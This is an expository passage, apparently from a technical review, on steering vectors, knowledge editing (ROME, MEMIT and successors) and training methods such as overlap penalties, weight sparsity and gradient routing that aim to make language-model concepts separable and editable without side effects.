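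This method predicted the right sign for 68–78% of the effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.27–0.39 with the measured side effects, while repeated measurements agreed at 0.79–0.91. Later layers clearly matter, but a linear map captures a modest part of what happens. The scores also depend on the judge model, and human raters reproduced the judge's ordering for only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

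Steering can also cause side effects by pushing a feature beyond its normal range. Suppose a feature's activation $x$ never exceeds 1 in ordinary text, and a later neuron that affects sentiment computes $\max(0,\ 0.2x - 0.5)$. The neuron never responds to the feature in ordinary text, so studying such text wouldn't reveal the connection. At $x = 5$, the strength Mueller and colleagues used, the neuron outputs 0.5. But overly strong steering can't be the whole explanation, because Ong and colleagues found side effects using only strengths at which the text stayed normal. Within that range, the effects grew roughly in proportion to strength, so weaker steering would mostly have shrunk the intended effect along with the side effects.

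### Neckties that come with beards

Some spillover comes from the data rather than the network. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common among men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that the directions for such concepts are also similar. When they added the "necktie" direction to a face in an image-generating model, the person gained a moustache and glasses as well as a necktie.

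Suppose the network keeps the two concepts perfectly separate, with a direction $n$ for neckties and a direction $b$ for beards. If half of the people with neckties have beards and a tenth of the others do, the difference between the two groups' average activation vectors is

$$n + (0.5 - 0.1)\,b = n + 0.4\,b$$

Steering with this vector adds 0.4 of a beard for every necktie, although the network represents the two separately. If beards are equally common in both groups of photographs, the difference is just $n$. But if the network represents a necktie as $n + 0.4b$, balancing the photographs doesn't change the difference. Balancing is therefore a simple way to test whether the beard component comes from the photographs or the network, as long as one knows which other concepts to balance.

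Erogullari and colleagues instead kept the existing photographs and penalised directions that weren't at right angles to each other. Their new "necktie" direction added a necktie with much less of the moustache and glasses. This suggests that the image model could represent a necktie separately and that those photographs caused much of the original problem, though the evidence is a few edited faces.

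They also ran a controlled test on a classifier for blond hair. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction improved the classifier only slightly on images with timestamps and made it considerably worse on clean ones. Removing the orthogonal version worked well on both.

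That damage may have come more from the correlation between timestamps and blond hair than from boxes. If one person in seven is blond, about 93% of the people in the timestamped photographs are blond, compared with 9% in the rest. The ordinary direction for "timestamp" would then contain a large component for blond hair, and removing that direction would erase what the classifier has to recognise.

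Correlated examples can even make a network seem to rely on something it has never encountered. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact, then tested it on images where the artefact often appeared with melanoma. As they raised that correlation from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance of all concepts. Their method, which considers all the concepts together, kept it below 1%, partly because it gives any variance that concepts share to the one that contributes most. That would be misleading if the network used both.

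*ConceptBasis* (2026) takes a similar approach to finding directions. A direction computed from images of aeroplanes also captures sky, so the method fits all the concept labels in one regression and estimates what each adds beyond the others. Like balancing, this works only for labelled concepts.

A related problem occurs when a vector captures what several targets have in common. The title of *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) states such a result. If two steering vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, each is the sum of a shared part with squared length $(1+c)/2$ and a specific part with squared length $(1-c)/2$. With a cosine of 0.9, the shared part makes up 95% of each vector's squared length. Either vector could then make a model talk more about both frameworks, by the same amount. An experimenter who measured only each vector's intended framework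 would report that both vectors worked.

Mueller and colleagues' sentences help separate the two causes. When the correlation between science and positive sentiment was only 0.1, the features still had large side effects. Raising it to 0.9 lowered mean selectivity in two of the six comparisons and increased it in the other four. Correlated examples do cause spillover, as the timestamps show, but removing them would still leave much of it.

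### What benchmarks count

Huang, who built an early benchmark for this problem with several co-authors, avoided unnaturally strong edits by copying values from one input to another. For *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), they collected facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. If a feature encodes a city's continent, copying its value from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia". Copying the same value into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The first test gives a score called Cause, the second a score called Iso (for isolation), and

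$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. Results only slightly above 0.5 are therefore unimpressive.

The isolation test is also too strict for some attributes. When an edit moves Paris to Japan, the benchmark still scores Europe as the correct continent. A model that also updated the continent would lose marks, even though the new country requires that change. Sakata and colleagues wanted to see changes of this kind when they moved Tokyo to France.

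Later benchmarks covered many more concepts but dropped the isolation test. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at a time in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than the plain difference between two averages. The score combines how strongly the concept appears, whether the reply follows the instruction and how fluent it is, so a method that added a second, unrequested concept to every reply could still score well.

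*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) observes that papers on steering a single concept usually report only the effect on that concept. It proposes subtracting the average effect on other concepts from the effect on the target. If a judge finds more of the target concept in 80% of steered replies and more of a typical non-target concept in 75%, the net effect is 5 percentage points.

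*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures general damage more broadly, combining eleven measures of side effects on the two Gemma-2 chat models. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects, although very weak steering sometimes improved other measures. No method that edits activation vectors did better than prompting when both the target and the side effects were counted. Prompting is a demanding comparison because the model processes the request as it would any other instruction.

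A steering vector that works on average can also have no effect on its target behaviour, or the opposite of the intended effect, for some inputs. Braun (2025) examined why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, computed from pairs of answers with and without each behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences within these pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two groups of answers well.

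If the differences all have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, each has a cosine of only about 0.32 with their average, so the vector fits no single example closely. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours.

In the thesis, seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. If two vectors have the same effect on the target concept, the difference between them has no net effect on it. Each vector may therefore contain a part that isn't needed for the target but could still change other concepts, though the thesis doesn't measure effects on them.

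### How far better directions help

Mueller and colleagues' best selectivity score is 1.29, for one feature in Pythia-70M. Steering that feature causes unrelated changes that add up to 78% of the intended one, an average of about 11% for each of seven values, which might be acceptable. They note that the best scores in their table are high, so at least some concepts have a selective feature, but these scores are high only relative to the others. The result shows that selective features are possible but offers little help in finding them, because the researchers could identify this one only after steering it and measuring every other concept. The concept someone needs to edit may also not have a selective feature.

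Supervised methods give stronger evidence that one concept can be edited without changing others. In RAVEL, a version of distributed alignment search trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others did best on Llama2-7B, ahead of SAEs, probes and principal components. Huang and colleagues tested it on cities and prompts it hadn't trained on, so it did more than memorise answers. But the benchmark checked only the short list of attributes that the method had been trained to preserve.

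Labelled data can also improve steering with SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reran the AxBench comparison after using labelled data to choose and name the SAE features. The features then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common method for finetuning a model by training a small number of extra weights. So the poor earlier results were partly due to choosing the wrong features. This is weaker evidence for selectivity, because the AxBench score doesn't measure effects on other concepts. The steering table of Mueller and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, since it includes three kinds of SAE but no supervised directions.

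Choosing the layer and the concept more carefully may also help. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) divides the gain in a target word's probability by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. This ratio tended to be higher for concepts that aligned well with the model's output space, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 across three models. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear classifier could detect all five kinds of factual concept, but none of them aligned with the output space and steering had no effect. Checking alignment takes little compute and could rule out bad edits in advance, but the ratio reflects only how much the unrelated predictions change, not which concepts are responsible.

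In November 2026, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, reported large gains from computing each edit along an isolated path. They take the activation vector $h$ at one token and run it through the remaining layers while blocking that token's access to all the others. Later tokens can use it, but nothing else from the earlier part of the prompt can reach them. The researchers then calculate the log-odds $S$ of the desired word at the end of the prompt, and the gradient $g$, which gives the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises $S$ fastest. To reach a target value $S^*$, the edit is approximately

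$$\Delta h = \frac{S^* - S}{\|g\|^2}\, g$$

To replace one concept with another, the researchers first push the old word's probability towards 1% and then the new word's towards 99%. They then put the edited vector back into the ordinary model, with nothing blocked, and look at the model's output.

To compute their main score, the researchers take the change in how often the new word is among the model's ten most likely next tokens, subtract the same change for the old word, and halve the result. Averaged over layers and four tasks, the score was 27.9 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B, against 10.2 for the next-best method. In Gemma 3 12B it was only 6.2, against 2.7. One task tests whether an edit carries over to related facts. After replacing France with China, the researchers ask about the capital, the language and the continent, and the answers should all be the ones for China. On this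 task the score in the Qwen model was 26.3, against 10.2 for the next-best method.

There is strong evidence, at least in some models, that the method improves control of the target concept. The main experiments don't show whether it leaves other concepts alone, because they don't test any concept that should stay the same. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also use the isolated path only to calculate the edit. Once they return the vector to the full model, anything that changed can affect every later token.

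The formula also gives the smallest edit that should reach the target. This edit can disturb another concept that a slightly larger edit would leave unchanged, as can moving to the nearest point that satisfies a signature's equations.

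## Editing facts stored in the weights

Steering works only while someone applies it, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged. Knowledge editing changes the weights, usually to correct or update one fact, so the new answer persists. Any damage persists too, and it can affect other text because the model processes everything it reads with the altered weights.

A fact in this research has three parts: a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). A fact links concepts rather than being a concept itself, but the conditions of location, reach and selectivity apply to it equally.

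### What should change when the Space Needle moves

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. To have reach, the edit must make the model give the new answer however the question is worded. The model must also place the tower in France and assign a lower probability to "The Space Needle is not in Paris". To be selective, the edit must leave the model still placing Pike Place Market in Seattle.

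It is not always clear which other facts an edit should change. The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle, so an edit that moves the Space Needle to another city may or may not need to move the fair too. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of this problem. If a model is edited to state that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, won the 1998 MVP award, it is unclear whether the edit should also put Miller on Jordan's team.

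The usual scores avoid this difficulty by not testing consequences at all. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use three of them. If $p$ is the probability of "Paris" before the edit and $p'$ the probability after it, the rewrite score is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, it scores 0.90, which is the rise divided by the largest possible rise. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts that keep the subject's name. The neighbourhood score is based on a similar subject with the same true answer, such as Pike Place Market. It is 1 minus the change in the probability of "Paris" for that subject, divided by the largest possible change. If that probability rose from 0.01 to 0.30, the score would be 0.71. An edited model could get full marks on all three scores and still answer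 that the Space Needle is in the United States.

### One edit, step by step

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs a prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the subject's starting vectors to obscure the subject. It then restores one internal vector at a time from the normal run and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward layers accounted for much more of the recovery than attention did.

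This pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. In such a layer, the neurons' activations form a list $k$, and the layer adds $Wk$ to the residual stream, where each column of $W$ is the fixed vector that one neuron contributes. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which a key $k$ (the subject) retrieves a value $Wk$ (what the model knows about it). Their editor, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, rewrites one entry of that memory in three steps:

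1. Find the key. Run the model on "Space Needle" after about 50 short random openings and average the neurons' activations at the last token. The result is $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Leave the weights alone and search for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
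3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $C$ is, up to a constant factor, the moment matrix from the signature theory, computed from neuron activations on Wikipedia text. It records which directions are most common in ordinary keys, and the formula avoids those directions. The added matrix has rank one, so it can only add multiples of a single vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, to the stream.

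The formula also shows what happens to other subjects. For another key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

so every subject whose key resembles the Space Needle's gets a share of the push towards Paris. Suppose keys have two numbers, the first active for all Seattle landmarks and the second only for the Space Needle. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and the market's is (1, 0). Without $C$, the market would get half of the push. If $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, because ordinary text uses the first number more, the market's share falls to a fifth. The correction reduces interference between the two facts but doesn't remove it.

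On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% of the time after. ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, a successor, spreads thousands of edits over several layers.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. To test this, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model GPT-J could reproduce, edited each one at nine layers, and compared the rewrite scores with the tracing results for the same fact and layer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

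The study found no relationship between tracing results and edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 changed them.

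The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This means that an edit to almost any layer can override a fact, probably because all layers add to the same residual stream. A strong enough push towards "Paris" at layer 6 can outweigh a contribution to "Seattle" from layer 18. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored.

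Researchers who use causal tracing may also be looking for something too compact. In their November 2026 work on neurons for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives counts of between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 test facts. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez.

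The wrong answer, Borges, is also a famous Latin American writer, so the edit removed the specific fact and left the broader category in place. This fits the view that many related concepts, each of which a researcher can read, jointly produce a fact. That makes the fact easier to locate but harder to edit selectively, because a neuron that represents Latin American literature presumably helps with other authors too. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

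### How shared structure spreads the damage

Nishi and colleagues studied side effects in an artificial world where they knew every fact. It has 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate rings, each in its own random order. Eight relations per ring connect an entity to those one to four places away in either direction. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations, and its internal vectors also formed rings. It recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and could usually combine two relations that had never appeared together in training.

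They then used ROME to change single facts. Each edited fact belonged to one ring, and ROME used facts from a second ring as examples of what to preserve. Because the rings are in unrelated random orders, nothing in the second ring should change. The table shows the effect on the second ring when the new answer was one to four places from the old one. Distortion measures how much the distances between entities' vectors changed.

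| Distance between old and new answer | Change in recall (points) | Change in two-step inference (points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −5.3 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | −71.2 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | −78.7 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | −78.9 | 27.28 |

Moving an answer by only two places destroyed most of the model's knowledge of an unrelated ring. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, distortion and loss of accuracy rose together ($r^2 = 0.905$), and plots of the worst cases no longer showed a ring. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. They attribute it to the network storing many facts in one shared shape, so that an edit that moves one fact out of place distorts the shape for all of them.

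The experiment doesn't fully rule out a simpler explanation. A longer move probably also needs a larger change to the weights, which could damage both accuracy and geometry without either causing the other. Nishi and colleagues consider their results compelling evidence for a causal link, but not a formal proof. A two-layer network also has much less room to keep facts apart than a large language model.

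They therefore repeated the test in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using MEMIT to insert false facts about months. The true answer to "January is followed eight months later by the month of" is September, and the edits changed it to August, July or June. After 36 such edits, all wrong by the same number of months, the model did worse on a general reasoning test, and the ring of months in its middle layers was more distorted. Both effects were larger when the false answers were further from the true ones. The distorted ring may be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause, though, because Feucht and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions by ordinary addition and forms the ring only afterwards.

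Even without a ring, shared structure can make facts harder to edit, because similar keys are hard to map to different values. Suppose a weight vector $w$ has to give +1 for one fact and −1 for another. If their keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then $w = (1, -1)$ works. If the keys are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), it takes $w = (0, 10)$, which is about seven times as long. This $w$ also multiplies the second number of any other input by 10, so even a small second number can produce a large, unwanted output.

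Facts that share a sentence pattern and a concept are likely to have similar keys. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, compared them with unrelated facts by editing batches of 100 in Llama 3 8B with MEMIT:

| Batch of 100 facts | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Random facts, translated into French and Chinese | 86% |
| Capital cities, in French | 71% |
| Capital cities, in Chinese | 64% |
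| Capital cities, half in each language | 56% |

AlphaEdit, a newer editor, showed a similar pattern. These failures mostly concern reach, since the edits interfered with each other and many never took effect. With only 100 facts per batch, the gap between French and Chinese could easily be chance, but the gap between random facts and the mixed batch is too large to be chance. Interference may still not be the cause of that larger gap. Capitals are among the best-known facts, and a fact that a model has seen thousands of times might be harder to change whatever else is in the batch. Testing a batch with one capital and 99 unrelated facts would help to separate the effect of familiarity from that of interference.

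Yu and colleagues' own editor tries to remove the shared part. It takes the difference $\Delta$ between the activation vectors for the desired statement and for the model's current answer. It also collects activation vectors for unrelated facts with the same sentence pattern and finds the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the edit uses only

$$\Delta_{\text{orth}} = \Delta - UU^\top\Delta$$

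This is the operation used to erase a concept along a probe's direction, applied here to the edit. A small added network learns to produce the corrected vector, and a gate learns to switch it on only at the subject's tokens. The original weights stay frozen, so the result is something like a permanently installed steering vector that switches on automatically.

### Why consequences don't follow automatically

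Keeping edits apart doesn't make their consequences follow. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, question the assumption that a small change to the weights carries over to whatever follows logically from the edited fact. Let $s(q)$ be the score a model gives to a statement $q$, and let $\phi_q$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights then changes the score by about

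$$\Delta s(q) \approx \phi_q^\top \Delta\theta$$

For every update that raises the score of "The Space Needle is in Paris" to lower the score of "The Space Needle is not in Paris" by the same amount, the gradients of the two scores must point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Chang and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.85 between the gradients of facts and their negations in current open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. If the gradients have equal length, an ordinary training step that raises the first statement's score by 1 would also raise the second's by about 0.85.

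Some of this similarity probably arises because they measured it in the last transformer block and the output layer, where both statements involve producing the same word, "Paris". Gradients for earlier layers might differ more. But the assumption requires opposing gradients, and the ones they measured are strongly similar.

For chains of facts, the problem is mathematical. "The Space Needle is in France" follows from two facts together, that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France. Chang and colleagues prove that if the gradient for "$p$ and $q$" depends only on the gradients for $p$ and $q$, in a way that respects linear updates, it must be a bilinear function $B(\phi_p, \phi_q)$, which is linear in each of its two inputs. This clashes with negation, as a short calculation shows. "$p$ and $p$" means the same as $p$, and "not $p$ and not $p$" means the same as "not $p$", so

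$$\phi_p = B(\phi_p, \phi_p) = B(-\phi_p, -\phi_p) = \phi_{\neg p} = -\phi_p$$

The two minus signs cancel inside $B$, and the only vector equal to its own negative is zero. No small update could therefore change the score for $p$ in a model that met both requirements.

Chang and colleagues note that their requirement is strict because it covers every possible update direction. An editor may choose a direction that happens to work, and large edits can have effects that the linear approximation misses. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in both Paris and France. But the change to France won't automatically follow from the change to Paris, so an editor has to aim for it and test for it.

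### What current editors achieve

On the usual tests, current editors do well even with many facts at once. Yu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B and scored them on CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts like the one about the Space Needle:

| Editor | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Unrelated facts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 9.6 | 11.5 | 88.0 |
| MEMIT | 94.6 | 69.6 | 88.3 |
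| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 92.9 | 67.3 |
| Orthogonal editing | 98.7 | 92.2 | 83.1 |

Hardly any of ROME's edits took effect, so its good score in the last column means little. Of the other methods, AlphaEdit generalised better than MEMIT but disturbed more unrelated facts. Orthogonal editing came close to AlphaEdit on generalisation and to MEMIT on preserving unrelated facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, all three preserved between 83% and 85% of unrelated facts, so orthogonal editing's advantage depends on the model. The comparison also can't separate the effect of removing shared directions from that of the gate.

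Edited models score considerably lower on harder questions. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) edited models that answer questions about images. One of their benchmarks includes several questions about the same picture. If an edit makes the model place a photographed tower in Paris, its answer about the tower's country should change, but its answer about the boat in front of the tower should not.

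The model's own activation vectors hardly distinguish questions related to an edit from unrelated questions about the same image. In BLIP2-OPT, the vector for the edited question had an average cosine of 0.75 with the related questions and 0.68 with the unrelated ones. Gu and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate the two groups, which changed the averages to 0.70 and 0.30. Questions that score at least 0.5 go through the edited weights, and the rest go through the original ones.

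| Model | Edited question (%) | Reworded question (%) | Unrelated text preserved (%) | Related question, same image (%) | Unrelated question, same image, preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT | 97.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 61.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.2 | 93.6 | 100 | 53.2 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 96.0 | 91.1 | 100 | 73.3 | 23.5 |

The edits do very well on the usual tests, shown in the first three columns, but much worse on the tests in the last two. In InternVL3.5, the edit changed the answers to more than three quarters of the unrelated questions about the same image, and this was the best result of the seven editors compared. On a second benchmark, the edited Gemma 3 correctly answered 45.2% of questions one logical step away from the edited fact, and the edited InternVL3.5 answered 18.6%. Putting the new fact into the prompt with some examples achieved 43.9% and 13.7% without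 changing any weights.

Real use would also involve a series of corrections over time. The success rate of Gu and colleagues' editor fell to nearly zero after only ten edits in a row. They attribute this to the component that computes the weight changes, which had learned from the original model and no longer suited the altered one. LiveEdit, a system designed for such sequences, remained stable over 100 edits. It gives each edit a small module and sends each question to the modules that match it. This design keeps the edits separate whether or not the original network stored those facts separately.

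## Training networks so that their concepts come apart

LiveEdit works around a network that may already have mixed its facts together. A different kind of training might prevent or undo the mixing, but that depends on why networks mix concepts. The Welch bound makes some overlap unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. But ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so when two arrangements of the same concepts predict the next token equally well, it doesn't favour the one that is easier to edit. Networks may therefore mix their concepts more than they have to. The signature theory would build separation into the architecture, with a dictionary of concepts at every layer. Other researchers keep the transformer as a starting point and change how it learns.

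### Penalising overlap

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, first retrain a dictionary and then adapt the network to it. They start with an SAE of 65,536 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, and train it further to minimise

$$\frac{\|\hat{h} - h\|}{\|h\|} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (f_j^\top f_k)^2$$

The first term is the relative reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the squared overlaps between the features' directions. There are about two billion pairs of features, so each training step penalises only the overlaps within a random sample of 1,024 features. The researchers then freeze the directions, insert the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tune the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder on maths word problems. Everything the later layers receive passes through the SAE, which activates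 20 features per token.

A theorem explains why this should help. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of features and later layers read each feature by taking its dot product with the vector. Raising feature $j$ by $\delta$ then also changes the reading of every other feature $k$ by $\delta f_j^\top f_k$. Miller and colleagues bound the resulting error in the model's output probabilities, averaged over all features. One term of the bound covers interference that was present before the edit, and the edit adds

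$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A\|^2\,\delta^2\,(d-1)\,\mu$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\mu$ is the average squared overlap between two of them, and $\|A\|$ is the strength with which the readings affect the output. The quantity $(d-1)\mu$ is the total squared overlap of an average feature with all the others. For a dictionary of this size it is at least 27.4, so no penalty can bring the bound to zero. The model with the strictest penalty used about a third fewer features than the one without a penalty. If the latter used its whole dictionary, this would lower the minimum for the features in use to about 18.

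The theorem assumes that features have length 1, that the vector is exactly their sum, and that the output is computed from the readings by a single linear map followed by the usual conversion into probabilities. Its bound also measures how far the output is from what perfect readings would have produced, which may not be what someone editing the network cares about. In the toy network from the first section, for example, the bound is zero because tense and sentiment are at right angles, yet reversing the tense still changes the warmth.

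The later layers of real networks are also nonlinear, so perpendicular features can have joint effects. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but 0 when only one of them is 1 and the other is 0. Switching off $a$ therefore also removes $b$'s effect through that neuron.

Miller and colleagues tested edits on 30 word problems about men, using 12 features for male first names. They switched off the feature for the name in the problem, added the feature for another name, and read the model's solution, covering 3,960 combinations. They ran a smaller version of the test with animals and locations. Each pair in the table gives the result without a penalty and with the strictest one. "Wording kept" is the share of the unedited solution that reappears in the same order in the edited one.

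| Concept swapped | New concept appears (%) | Correct answers (%) | Wording kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 62.2 / 74.9 | no significant difference | 76.3 / 77.3 |
| Animals | 90.6 / 93.4 | 62.8 / 72.5 | 76.1 / 81.9 |
| Locations | 60.0 / 56.4 | 91.4 / 91.4 | 89.8 / 89.4 |

For names, control of the target improved most clearly, and it also improved in a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B. The amount of wording kept, which is closer to a measure of selectivity, rose by only one point for names and fell with two weaker penalties. Locations did not improve at all, perhaps because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a solution often doesn't need to repeat where the problem takes place. There were also only seven location problems.

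The arithmetic is an easy test of side effects because the answer doesn't depend on who is buying the ties. A harder test would be to change a price or a quantity and check that only the steps that use it change. In one case the researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature that normally fires on aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman. The result is sensible, but it is a joint effect, since the later layers evidently combined "aqua" with the need for a man's name.

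The penalty did not lower the model's accuracy on a standard set of maths problems, so at least some of the overlap in the original dictionary was unnecessary. However, this evidence comes from models tuned for one kind of task.

### Cutting most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restrict the weights instead of the features in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates would require connections that are scarce. Rotating the stream makes no difference in an ordinary transformer, but here it would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights. Individual coordinates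 may therefore come to represent concepts.

The researchers trained such models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects any opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

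The circuits still performed their tasks when Gao and colleagues froze every other part of the network at its average value, and deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. This is good evidence of location and, within these narrow tasks, of reach. Selectivity is less certain, because the main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the task uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, and editing the same parts would then disturb those purposes too.

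*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. This figure probably overstates the compute needed for separation itself, because part of the increase comes from hardware. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, concepts still spread over several units that also do other things. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network in its own right.

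Gao and colleagues consider training leading models this way infeasible. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their activation vectors. Changing the quotation-mark number in the sparse model and translating the change to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make it write a colon, had a weaker effect.

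### Sending chosen knowledge to chosen weights

Ordinary training updates each weight according to its gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these gradients depending on the text, so that selected text can update only a chosen part of the network. The network still makes its predictions as usual.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model so that predicting the word "California" could send gradients through only one number of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Adding to that number afterwards made the model write about California. The words most closely aligned with it were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which the researchers had not routed. They call this spread absorption, which is unrelated to the feature absorption that affects SAEs. Absorption is useful when labels are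 incomplete, because training on unlabelled text about the same subject tends to use and update the same part of the network. It also makes the resulting unit broader than the concept the researcher chose.

Their largest test tried to confine virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so deletion alone did not selectively remove virology. The researchers then trained the model on a little ordinary text to repair it, and retrained it on two virology examples. After that, the loss increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text.

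Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this collateral damage in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, letting text labelled as biology update only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. Some of the other text trained the model to work with those parts switched off. After they deleted those parts, the model's general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. Restoring its biology knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method.

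They also measured how much knowledge ends up in the wrong part of the network when labels are missing, using stories in English and Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the parts of the network not meant to learn Spanish learned about as much of it from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 1 million.

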